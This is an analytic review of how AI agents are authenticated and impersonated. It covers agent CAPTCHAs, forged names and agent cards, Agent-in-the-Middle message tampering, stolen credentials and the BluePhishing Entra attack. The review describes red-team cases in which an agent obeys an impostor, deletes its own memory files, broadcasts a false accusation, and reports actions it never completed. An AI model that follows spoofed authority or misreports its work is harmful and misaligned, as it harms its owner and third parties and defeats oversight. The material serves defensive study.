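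Xu and colleagues call 148 seconds a strict lower bound, but it assumes an average reading speed and a report of average length. The shortest report, at 352 tokens, would lower the figure to about 82 seconds, and a person who guessed the right paragraph wouldn't have to read the rest. Even so, a person reads only 75 tokens in 15 seconds at the assumed speed, about a ninth of an average report. An unaided person would have little chance of passing three rounds in a row, although a trial with real people would be better evidence than a simulation.

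The evidence that the test keeps out scripts is weaker. The paper includes a theorem that anything lacking the ability to act, reason or remember will almost always fail, but the proof assumes that such a participant can almost never solve the challenge within the time limit. The team did not run scripts against the test to check this assumption.

Another weakness is that the prototype's 540 possible sessions draw on only 180 separate questions. A person who had collected the answers and used a simple script to look them up would pass in well under 15 seconds. This undercuts Xu and colleagues' argument that such variety makes it infeasible to prepare answers in advance. They recommend retiring material once outsiders have seen it, which would limit the problem but require producing new reports continually.

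### Letting an agent take the test

Intruders will find it easier to have an agent take the test than to answer within the time limit themselves. They can then use whatever the site gives to successful applicants, such as an API key, to post messages they wrote themselves. The trial with Claude Code showed that an ordinary coding agent is enough for this.

Xu and colleagues argue that a person working with an AI assistant will exceed the time limit if the person takes part in any step of the challenge. If the model completes every step alone, then by their definition an agent took the test. That is a reasonable account of who passed, but it doesn't establish who will write the next message. They also concede that a person whose tools meet all the requirements in time "cannot be excluded by construction". They recommend using the test alongside identity checks, but those wouldn't rule out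 a person either.

A site could repeat the test at unpredictable times. This would catch someone who had borrowed an agent for a few minutes, but an intruder with their own agent could leave it running to answer the tests while they typed. Repeated testing would still make the deception more expensive and slightly harder to keep up.

Testing every message has the same weakness if the puzzle is unrelated to the message. Moltbook introduced this kind of check on 25 February, requiring a maths puzzle to be solved before a new post became publicly visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts rose from 12,176 a day in the week before the change to 31,629 a day in the week after, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other accounts on the same day, so the puzzle may have had little to do with either increase.

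Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the check failed because it didn't reduce spam, but their figures allow a more favorable reading. The share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, which works out to about 7,300 verified posts a day before the change and 8,700 after it. Most of the surge was therefore unverified posts, which readers would not have seen if the rule worked as Moltbook described. The spam figures seem to include these posts. Either way, the comparison can't be used to estimate how many people were posting as agents.

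A stricter design would time the message itself, by showing a participant a new post and accepting a reply only if it arrived within a few seconds. This would stop most people from reading the post and typing an answer by hand. A person could still steer an agent by telling it beforehand what to argue, or by having it adapt a prepared statement to each post. The rule would also shut out legitimate agents that run on slow models or ask their owners before posting. It could be worthwhile for a site mainly concerned with keeping out hand-typed text.

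Xu and colleagues also suggest that agents could test each other when they first meet, using challenges they invent on the spot. This would work without a central authority, but an intruder could delegate this test too, by forwarding the challenge to an unrelated agent that answers questions and passing back its reply. The median answer time is 7.1 seconds and the limit is 15, so the intruder would usually have enough time.

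### Separating agents from scripts

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), published in October by two members of the aCAPTCHA team, addresses the problem of junk requests. A script can flood a web service using almost no computing power, while an agent has to run a language model each time it reads or decides something. Services that welcome agents may want to reserve their capacity for clients that do this computation. The test looks for evidence that a language model took part in the interaction, by interpreting information, selecting an action or producing a response. Unlike the team's earlier work, it doesn't need to keep people out.

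A malicious agent meets this standard, and so does a person who gets a model to solve the challenge. Xu and Li accept this and compare it to spammers paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. Delegating the test would defeat a system meant to exclude people, but this test is meant only to ensure that whoever passes it has paid for some use of a model.

The challenge is again a technical report followed by a question. Software fills a template with randomly chosen facts and calculates the correct answer from the same facts, so the server can create and mark a challenge in less than a millisecond. A typical report has about 820 words, and the question might ask which of two substances had the higher measurement. Eight language models answered 100 questions each and got 96.5% right overall, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. An answer used an average of 1,647 tokens, including both the text the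 model read and the text it wrote.

Unlike the earlier trial, this one included scripts. One searched the report for keywords from the question and picked nearby text, and it got 21% right. The other used fixed patterns to extract facts and got 4% right. If the first script could keep trying, five independent attempts would give it a 69% chance of passing at least once. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance to about 1% per attempt. An average model would then pass about 90% of the time, but the weakest of the eight would pass only about 61% of the time.

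Attackers could also write better scripts than these. Someone who collected enough challenges might reconstruct the templates, so Xu and Li recommend replacing the library periodically. They also suggest screening out questions that simple scripts can answer.

In a separate experiment, Xu and Li tried to recognise agents from their ordinary behaviour on a web page, without any puzzle. Twelve people and several scripts and agents did three shopping tasks on a test website, for a total of 720 visits. The researchers extracted 40 features, including scrolling, mouse movement and timing, and trained four classifiers on them. The classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average and recognised every human visit in the test data. Their errors came from confusing scripts with agents.

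These results are promising but rest on a narrow sample. The test data included 24 human visits, from four people. The same scripts and agent programs appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise those particular programs. Xu and Li call for a larger study. The approach also needs a web page that can record clicks and scrolling. It would have far fewer signals to work with on a forum like Moltbook, where agents send requests straight to the server.

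The agents in this experiment were no faster than the people. The median visit lasted about 44 seconds for agents and 39 for people, and agents paused longer between requests (3.2 seconds against 0.6). aCAPTCHA relies on agents reading long passages much faster than people do, but that advantage may disappear when an agent has to look at a page, choose a button and wait for the next page to load. Xu and Li consider request timing an unreliable indicator because a client can easily alter it.

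A client can also use a model to pass one challenge and then send many requests with a script. Frequent challenges would prevent this, but legitimate agents would have to spend tokens on them too. At Moltbook's posting rate in the week after 25 February, one challenge per post would have used about 52 million tokens a day across the site. Having to pass a challenge for every post might discourage somebody who wants to publish a million advertisements, but it would hardly matter to an intruder who needs a purchasing agent to accept just one false notice about a bank account.

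## Impersonating a particular trusted agent

Impersonation means passing as a particular agent or role that others trust. For example, a purchasing agent is more likely to accept a false notice about a bank account if the notice seems to come from a supplier's agent it already deals with. An intruder can copy a name, publish a false listing, alter a genuine agent's messages in transit, or use a stolen credential. These methods need different kinds of access, and a check that stops one may not stop another.

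### A copied name or a claimed role

The easiest method is to use somebody else's name. On chat services such as Discord, users choose their own display names and can copy each other's, though each account also has a permanent ID. An agent that recognises people only by display name will take orders from anyone who copies a trusted user's name.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried this in a field study, *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026). They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with an owner, its own virtual machine and a lasting memory, and connected them to Discord and email. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands on their machines and edit their own instruction files. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases of failure and five in which an attack didn't work as planned.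 It aimed to show that such failures can happen, so it doesn't estimate how often they do.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account ID hadn't changed and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash had no earlier messages to compare it with and accepted the researcher as its owner.

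Ash then complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and instructions, take a new name and give the impostor administrative access. One screenshot shows Ash only preparing the shutdown, and in other cases in the study, agents reported actions they hadn't completed. But another screenshot shows Ash changing the files, so the deception had real effects. Several researchers had tried and failed to pass as an owner before this attempt worked.

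After the two weeks, a researcher used the same method to report an invented emergency. Posing as Chris, the researcher told Ash that a named man was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message. Ash would have posted the accusation on Moltbook too, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason. Anyone who checked the sender would have found that the emails really came from Ash.

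In both cases the impostor posed as a person, but the method should work just as well for an agent's account on the same service. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's account ID in the agent's permanent instructions so that the agent can check it in any channel. This protects the agent on only one service, since the owner will have a different ID, or none, on others.

Some researchers got what they wanted from the agent Ash without impersonating anyone. One, who was not Ash's owner, complained about lost messages and said that time was short, and Ash handed over a list of 124 emails. Another steered Ash through a "constitution" that the researcher could edit.

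An intruder can also claim authority in the message itself, without changing the account name. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on teams of four agents in five fields, including finance and healthcare, by adding phrases such as "As requested by the admin" to harmful requests. Across ten models, the teams carried out the requests an average of 78% to 82% of the time, depending on which of three AutoGen arrangements they used.

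These figures don't show how much the claim of authority contributed. In one arrangement, malicious instructions without such a claim succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 78% for requests that falsely claimed authority. The two tests used different tasks, but the similar rates suggest that many of these agents would have obeyed a harmful request from anyone. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also several generations old.

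In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher sent an agent more than 14 variations of similar claims, formatted as administrator commands and configuration changes, and it refused them all. However, the requests were plainly suspicious (one was for instructions on hotwiring a car), so the agent may have objected to the content rather than the false authority.

Automated search can also lead an attacker to impersonation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes work by Zhang and Yang in which a model repeatedly improved attacking agents and defending agents against each other. The attackers first asked directly for private information, then turned to impersonation over several messages and forged consent.

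The software that delivers a message records which account sent it, and an operator can use that record to reject a claimed identity that doesn't match. This check would have exposed the false Chris, provided the operator had stored the real owner's ID beforehand.

### A false listing

An agent that needs a new partner may have no stored ID to check. In A2A it relies on agent cards, which providers write themselves. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that a coordinating agent gets card addresses from a registry, from its own settings or from a standard location on a provider's website. It downloads the cards and puts their text into its model's context, and the model decides which agent suits the task.

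The name, description and list of skills on a card are free text, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are true. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, lists the lack of required proof of an agent's abilities as one of the gaps that attackers can exploit even when all the software follows the specification.

An impostor can copy a real agent's card, change the address and publish it on another domain. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described this attack in the month that Google released the protocol. According to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), attackers can forge the abilities listed on a card or insert a false address because providers don't have to sign their cards.

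Qiao and colleagues tested whether a model would choose an impostor agent. They used the agent-selection part of a sample A2A system and added a second card for its airline-ticket agent that listed a different address. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then selected an agent for each of 106 flight-booking requests.

Making the name on the duplicate card three times longer backfired, and the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. Repeating the description three times worked much better. The models then chose the duplicate in 89.6% of cases and a coordinating agent in the rest, and never chose the original ticket agent.

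The team also compared two descriptions of similar length, one positive and one negative. The models chose the positive one about 98% of the time, but the comparison is unrealistic because few providers would describe themselves negatively. When the two descriptions were closer in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

The experiment stopped once the model had chosen an agent, so it doesn't show what the impostor could have obtained next. Qiao and colleagues also report no trial with two identical cards, which would have shown whether the models favoured a certain position in the list. Newer models may choose more carefully. Still, an attacker can repeat a description with almost no effort, and in this test doing so took every booking from the genuine ticket agent.

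*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent has to find one genuine card among ten altered copies. An agent guessing at random would choose a false card ten times out of eleven, or 91% of the time. A high failure rate may therefore mean that the cards contained nothing to help the agent identify the genuine one, however capable its model was.

Few organisations seem to publish cards yet. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators classed 282 of them as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, and its description included an instruction to make Einstein the top recommendation. Its provider was trying to manipulate other agents but wasn't posing as anyone else. But the annotators judged the cards by their contents alone,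 so they would probably have classed a faithful copy of a genuine card as benign.

The same team built a screening system, SECCARD, in which a separate model with no tools reads each card before the coordinating agent does. With GPT-5.5 as the screening model, it caught 97.0% of 600 cards that the researchers had altered and wrongly flagged 1.7% of 60 unaltered ones. Among the 310 published cards, it caught 25 of the 28 that the annotators distrusted but flagged 14 harmless ones. Results depended heavily on the screening model. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 46% of the harmless cards, which would make it impractical for automatic screening.

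Screening works on exaggerated claims and hidden instructions, but a plain copy of a legitimate agent card contains neither. To detect the copy, the coordinating agent has to compare the card's address with one from an independent source, such as the supplier's contract.

An attacker can impersonate an agent by taking over its endpoint, the address where it receives messages. Messages sent to the correct address then go to the attacker, who can take the agent's business without competing for it. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports a successful endpoint hijack against a running system on Fetch.ai, a platform for agents.

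### Messages altered on the way

An attacker can also change the messages between agents without altering the agents' names or addresses. The receiver then gets a message from a familiar agent at the expected time, with only the content falsified.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was the first to demonstrate this against teams of language-model agents, with an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker controls no member of the team but can read and change every message sent to one victim. The attacker knows the team's task, but not how the team is organised or which models it uses.

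The attacker's own language model reads each intercepted message, assesses whether its previous instructions brought the attacker's goal closer, and writes new instructions for the victim. If the victim follows them, its replies spread the attacker's influence to the rest of the team under the victim's name.

He and colleagues built teams of GPT-4o agents in AutoGen and a similar framework called Camel, and gave them exam questions and programming problems. Depending on the test, the attacker tried to make the team refuse to help, change its exam answer, or add a function to its program that scanned the names of a user's files.

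In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, presented at the AAAI conference, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the attack that is harder to notice. Their attacker works over several rounds of conversation and can leave a message untouched if changing it would be too risky. Any message it changes must stay close to the original on two numerical measures of similarity.

The attacking model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and needs training. A search program tries sequences of changes on a simulated team, and another model estimates how much damage each change does. The attacking model then learns to prefer the more damaging changes. This training raised its success rate from 32–36% to 75–90%, depending on the type of task.

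Both studies compared ways of connecting the agents. The table averages the success rates over all the tasks, goals and frameworks in each study's main comparison.

| How the agents are connected | He and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, with each agent passing its work to the next | 91% | 83% |
| Every agent talks to every other | 84% | 80% |
| Tree, with agents reporting to a parent | 76% | 85% |
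| Random connections | 71% | Not tested |

In a chain, every later agent depends on the message that the attacker changed, and no earlier agent can object. He et al. suggest that discussion lets the other agents challenge a suspicious claim. But the tree, which did fairly well in their tests, was the most vulnerable arrangement in the later study. An operator therefore can't rely on the team's arrangement to stop this attack.

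The victim's position in the conversation can matter more. In a fully connected AutoGen team answering biology questions, the attacker changed the answer 43.9% of the time when it intercepted messages to the second speaker, and 95.3% of the time when it intercepted messages to the third and last speaker, after whom no other agent could disagree.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, which is organised as a chain, the attack succeeded at least 75% of the time whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45% to 69% of attempts through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev sets a specific goal and output for each phase of work, which leaves less room for a strange instruction, but the agents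 that write the code still have to decide what goes into it.

The rates in the two columns aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues gave the attacker fixed goals, while the attacker in the later study chose a goal to suit each task, which probably made success easier. The teams also used different models.

Yan and colleagues measured stealth by having another model check every message for signs of malice, relevance to the task and consistency with its sender. Their attack's stealth score averaged about 74% in the main comparison, while the averages for Agent-in-the-Middle were below 40%. However, the success rates appear to include attacks that the checking model would have caught. If each altered message has a 74% chance of escaping detection, independently of the others, three in a row will all escape only about 41% of the time. The researchers also don't report how often the checking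 model flags honest messages.

For a real attacker, the hardest part would be getting between the agents, and both studies assume the attacker already has that access. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run as ordinary code in which agents pass messages directly. An intruder would first have to take control of that software, and could then do much worse than edit messages. Agents on separate servers are more exposed, but an encrypted connection protects their messages from anyone who merely watches the network. An attacker would have a better chance by controlling a relay that decrypts messages before passing them on. Even then, a signature that covers the message itself would reveal a change, as would comparing the sender's copy with the receiver's.

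### A stolen credential

An intruder with a stolen credential doesn't have to imitate anything, because the token is valid, the account ID matches the stored one, and the message arrives through the usual channel. Anyone who copied one of Moltbook's exposed keys could have posted as the agent it belonged to until the site reset the keys.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate provider's website and replaces its agent card. Customers who have vetted the provider and listed it as an approved partner will then trust the attacker for the same reasons. A2ABreak reports that the protocol lets each developer decide how to limit credentials. A stolen token may therefore permit much more than the task its owner obtained it for.

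Attackers can steal secrets from agents themselves. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* reports a sequence of attacks on a running CoralOS system, another platform for agents. The sequence starts with a message delivered through the marketplace, continues with the theft of secrets and ends with the takeover of a wallet. The message worked as intended in at least 99% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 68% on GPT-4o, but never on the Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro models.

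Once a thief has the credential, only unusual behaviour can reveal them. Suppose a supplier's agent has sent nothing but invoices for two years, and now asks the purchasing agent to change the supplier's bank account. The request deserves a closer look, but it may be legitimate, since honest suppliers also change banks.

This kind of monitoring is difficult when attacks are rare. Suppose a thief sends one forged request while the monitor also receives 10,000 honest ones. A monitor that catches 90% of forged requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one. A careful thief can also keep to the account's usual style. The checking model used by Yan and colleagues looked for messages that were out of character for their sender, and missed most of the subtle changes.

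Agents may be better at spotting manipulation if they compare the requests they have received. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug pointed out that the researcher had approached both of them the same way, first talking about research and then making requests about files. Mira then said that it would stop complying. The researcher used their own name, but the same comparison could expose someone using a stolen account.

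Asking the suspicious account to confirm its identity doesn't help. Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. The agents correctly rejected this false story, but they checked it by asking Andy's Discord account and treated the reply as proof. A thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. Each agent also took the other's agreement as support, although both had relied on the same account.

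The researcher offered other evidence, including a photograph and answers to personal questions. Doug sensibly refused it because the sender controlled both. But an owner who really had lost their accounts would then have no way to regain the agents' trust. Owner and agent would need to agree on a separate contact in advance, just as the manufacturer can call its supplier on the number already on file.

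The table compares the four methods. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that researchers staged themselves, even where they used real services.

| What the intruder forges | Access needed | Evidence from real systems | Evidence from laboratories | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name or role | An account that can message the agent | Shapira and colleagues deceived their own agent on Discord | 78% to 82% success for claims of authority in tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, with no measure of how much the claim contributed | Compare the account ID with one stored in advance |
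| A listing | A web domain or an entry in a registry | Researchers hijacked an endpoint on Fetch.ai; a survey of 310 published cards identified no impostor | Models chose a padded duplicate 89.6% of the time in tests by Qiao and colleagues | Compare the card's address with one from an independent source |
| The content of a message | Control of a link or relay between agents | Neither study attacked a system in public use | Average success of 71% to 91% for He and colleagues and 80% to 85% for Yan and colleagues | Verify the sender's signature on the message itself |
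| Nothing, because the credential is genuine | A stolen key or control of the agent's account | Moltbook exposed about 1.5 million keys, with no confirmed misuse; researchers stole secrets on CoralOS | Two agents asked a possibly stolen account to vouch for itself | Confirm unusual requests through a separate contact agreed in advance |

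## What credentials and signatures prove about a sender

A signature connects a message to a particular key and lets the receiver detect changes made on the way. Suppose the supplier's agent had signed its notice about the new bank account. The manufacturer could tell that the notice came from someone with the supplier's key and, if the signature covered the whole message, that nobody had altered the account number. It still wouldn't know whether the supplier had changed banks.

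### How a signed request works

Signing uses a pair of linked keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The supplier's software calculates a signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one digit of the signed text has changed.

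An API key offers less protection than a signature because the sender has to reveal the key in every request. Services often store a copy too, as Moltbook did. If Moltbook's agents had signed their posts, the site would have needed only their public keys, which someone who read the database couldn't have used to post. But the database also accepted changes from outsiders, who might have been able to replace an agent's public key with their own.

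Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version of Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests sent by programs. With it, the supplier's notice would travel as follows:

1. The supplier publishes its public key in a file on its website, called a key directory.
2. The supplier's agent signs the request and adds the directory's address, an identifier for the key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
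3. The manufacturer's server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key.
4. The server checks the signature and the expiry time before passing the message to the purchasing agent.

The directory's address identifies the sender, so the supplier can replace its keys and keep the same identity. A sender can claim any address, but the claim proves nothing until the server finds the signing key there.

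A small programming mistake can undo this protection. The server normally stores the keys it downloads. If it files them by key identifier alone, an intruder can send one request from their own address so that the server stores their key, then sign a second request that claims the supplier's address. The server finds that the intruder's stored key matches the signature and credits the message to the supplier. The supplier can't detect this, because nobody has contacted its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up each key together with the address that published it.

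Web Bot Auth requires the signature to cover the receiving site's name and the directory's address, but not the body of the request, which contains the notice with the bank details. Someone who saw the request at a relay or in a log could attach the same signature to a notice with a different account number. To prevent this, the supplier's agent has to add a hash of the body and sign that as well. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a company that accepts payment details should require it.

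An attacker can also resend an exact copy of a signed message, which is called a replay. Replaying a request to pay an invoice could produce a second payment. The expiry time limits how long a copy works, and Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. For stronger protection, the sender can include a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the receiver can reject any message whose nonce it has already seen. Web Bot Auth permits nonces but doesn't require them.

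Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The supplier can remove the key from its directory, but other servers will accept it until they refresh their stored copies. The sample directory in the draft lets servers keep copies for a day. A shorter expiry time on signatures doesn't help much, because a thief with the private key can keep signing new messages. Servers must keep their stored keys when a directory is unreachable, so that an outage doesn't disable every agent that depends on it. An attacker who could block access to the directory might therefore delay the removal of a stolen key.

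### What each mechanism proves

The other mechanisms in the table also rely on a credential, but they prove different things about its holder. OAuth is a standard in which a login server issues tokens for limited access to a service. Mutual TLS requires both ends of an encrypted connection to prove their identity, whereas normally only the server does. A decentralised identifier is a name that its owner controls through a key, without a central registry. The owner can combine it with a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the owner by somebody else.

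| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The sender has a secret that the service accepts | In common use |
| OAuth token | A login server issued the token for certain kinds of access, and the sender has it | Established standard |
| Mutual TLS | Each end of the connection has the private key for its certificate | Established standard |
| Signed A2A agent card | The card hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it | Optional part of A2A 1.0 |
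| Web Bot Auth | Somebody with a key from a certain web address signed the covered parts of the request | Draft standard, already in use at Cloudflare |
| Decentralised identifier with verifiable credential | The sender controls the identifier, and a named issuer vouched for certain facts | Established web standards, with research proposals for agents |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | A registered agent has authorization for a purchase, linked to a consumer | Visa's own protocol, built on Web Bot Auth |

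Mutual TLS protects only the connection, so unlike a signature on the message it can't reveal a change made at a relay.

Two programs may format the same agent card differently. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the software therefore puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, before signing it. The signature identifies the key and includes the address where a client can download it.

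An impostor who copies a signed card and changes the agent's address makes the signature invalid. But they can remove the signature, because A2A allows unsigned cards, or sign the altered card with their own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, therefore advises clients to decide in advance which signers they accept and what to do when a key is withdrawn.

It is unclear how many public cards are signed. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, describes adoption of the cards themselves as early but accelerating. Signing is becoming easier. For example, AG2, a framework for building agents, can sign every card it publishes once the developer supplies a key.

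Web Bot Auth is closer to general use, although its rules may still change. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, took over the draft from its two authors, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Slides from an earlier IETF meeting list public implementations in five programming languages and include replay among the open questions. Xu and Li note that Cloudflare has a programme for recognising signed agents. Google's reCAPTCHA uses the signatures as one sign that a visitor is an agent.

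With decentralised identifiers, the supplier could show a credential from, say, a trade association confirming that the identifier belongs to the supplier. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether to trust the association. Xu and Li cite AgentDID, a research system that applies this approach to agents.

Visa's protocol comes closest to showing whether a sender has the authority to make a request. Xu and colleagues describe it as letting merchants identify registered agents, link them to consumers and control payments. It is meant for shopping, so it wouldn't show whether a supplier's agent is allowed to change a bank account.

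The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more general guidance. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) also asked the public how to audit agents' actions and limit prompt injection, and took comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement for a conference session.

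NIST then published a series of articles, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026). On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE summarizes the comments but still asks whether a demonstration would be the best next step. Companies choosing a mechanism now have no finished NIST design for agents to follow.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

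The manufacturer's payment system also needs to know whose request the purchasing agent is carrying out. Web Bot Auth doesn't cover this, but OAuth can. Suppose Dana in the finance department asks the agent to update the supplier's record. Under an OAuth extension called token exchange, the company's login server could issue a token with these contents:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Dana, for whom the agent is acting |
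| Actor | The purchasing agent |
| Audience | The payment system, which is the only service that should accept the token |
| Scope | Edit supplier records |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue |

The payment system can then apply Dana's permissions and record both names. The scope would still let a deceived agent enter any account number for any supplier. Another OAuth extension lets a token describe a single transaction. If the token specified the supplier and the account that Dana had checked, the payment system could reject a different account.

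Kirk (2026), in *Agents run amok*, recommends using tokens that expire quickly, allow only narrow access and are used on behalf of a real user, and recording every grant and action. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the advice follows from what happened to Moltbook's long-lived keys.

Some of this information can disappear when the purchasing agent passes the job to another agent. If it hands over its token, the second agent can do everything the token permits, and the payment system's records will list the wrong agent. If the second agent uses its own token instead, Dana's name is missing and the payment system applies the second agent's permissions, which is how a confused deputy arises.

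A better method is for the second agent to exchange the token for a new one with a narrower scope. The new token can name Dana, the second agent and the agents that handled the job earlier. Under the OAuth standard, however, a service must not use the earlier agents' names to decide whether to grant access.

Even a complete list of names doesn't show why the agent made the request. If the purchasing agent took the account number from an outsider's message, the token still shows only that Dana allowed the agent to edit supplier records. Web Bot Auth has a similar limit. An agent that forwards a request can add its own signature over the original one. The added signature is evidence that the original was there, but Meunier and Major state that it doesn't express consent or delegation.

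### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

Attackers are already using stolen credentials. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, a hacking framework built on AI agents, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for OAuth secrets. Other agents then used the compromised applications inside the organisations that owned them.

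Signing keys are just as vulnerable if an operator stores them carelessly. Kirk describes how O'Reilly, the hacker who tested Moltbook, found OpenClaw control panels open to the internet that exposed signing keys, API keys and OAuth tokens. Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a single leak, but an intruder who controls the agent's computer can often obtain fresh ones. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

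A clerk at the supplier who can use the agent's key can pose as the agent without stealing anything, since the key doesn't show who is using it. Google's label for agent traffic doesn't reliably show this either, since Xu and colleagues found that it depends on what the sender declares about itself. Giving the clerk and the agent separate credentials would make records clearer when people use their own, but it wouldn't stop a clerk who can still reach the agent's key.

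Signatures are also valid when the supplier's honest agent passes on a lie it was told. They may make the false notice more convincing before the payment, although afterwards they help by showing which company passed on the lie.

### BluePhishing

An attacker can also trick an administrator into giving a malicious agent a genuine identity. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) demonstrates this in Microsoft Entra, the system many companies use to manage logins and permissions. Entra now issues identities to AI agents much as it does to ordinary applications, and Proofpoint argues that this creates many of the same opportunities for abuse.

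Entra creates agents from a template called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that one organisation can publish a blueprint and others can install it. Each installation can produce up to 250 agent identities, but only the blueprint has a credential. Anyone who has that credential can use it to get a token as the blueprint, then exchange that token for one as any of its agents. Datadog warned in June that an attacker who broke into a blueprint's publisher could reach agents at all the publisher's customers.

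In BluePhishing, the attacker is the publisher. They create a blueprint in their own Microsoft account and send the victim a link to Microsoft's real approval page, according to *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. An administrator can approve access for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can share only their own access.

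After approval, Entra adds the blueprint to the victim's system and automatically allows it to create agents. The attacker also needs the organisation's identifier and the details of an employee to name as the agent's sponsor, the person responsible for it. Proofpoint found that outsiders can learn these identifiers without breaking in. The attacker can then create an agent inside the victim's organisation and obtain a token for it using the blueprint's own secret, without ever needing an employee's password.

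The blueprint can also request permissions that all its agents will inherit. Proofpoint used inherited permissions to read information about the organisation's users and groups. In its tests, inherited user permissions didn't appear in Entra's listings, so an administrator who inspected a new agent could underestimate its access. Microsoft blocks agents from holding some of the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but Datadog notes that other powerful roles remain available, including one that controls the company's email system.

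Proofpoint told Microsoft about the technique before publishing it, and has found no evidence that attackers have used it. The figure of 250 agents in some headlines is Microsoft's limit for one blueprint in one organisation, so it describes only the potential scale of an attack.

Microsoft also planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November, as Redmond (2026) reported in October in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*. Antipov writes that this could give attackers more opportunities. BluePhishing doesn't depend on the change, because the attacker makes the blueprint in their own account. The new setting would probably matter more to someone who had already taken over an employee's login.

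Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check the permissions they request, and watch Entra's logs for new agents. The first measure is the most valuable, because once someone has approved a blueprint, its agents present genuine tokens issued by Microsoft. A company can control the approval, but it can't separately remove the blueprint's right to create agents.

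### Privacy, registries and small developers

Reliable identification makes it harder to run an agent under a pseudonym. Meunier and Major expect the identity behind a Web Bot Auth key to be public, and say the protocol is the wrong choice for anyone who doesn't want their agent identified. They advise against tying a key to an individual, and suggest naming it after a company or a role. That works for a large company, but a role name on a hobbyist's personal website still points to the hobbyist. Replacing the key doesn't restore privacy either, because the website's address stays the same.

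Key lookups can also reveal where an agent goes, because each time a site downloads the agent's directory, the directory's host learns that the site is probably dealing with that agent. A company that hosted directories for thousands of agents might learn a good deal this way. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal for A2A, addresses a different privacy problem by letting an agent reveal only selected parts of a signed card.

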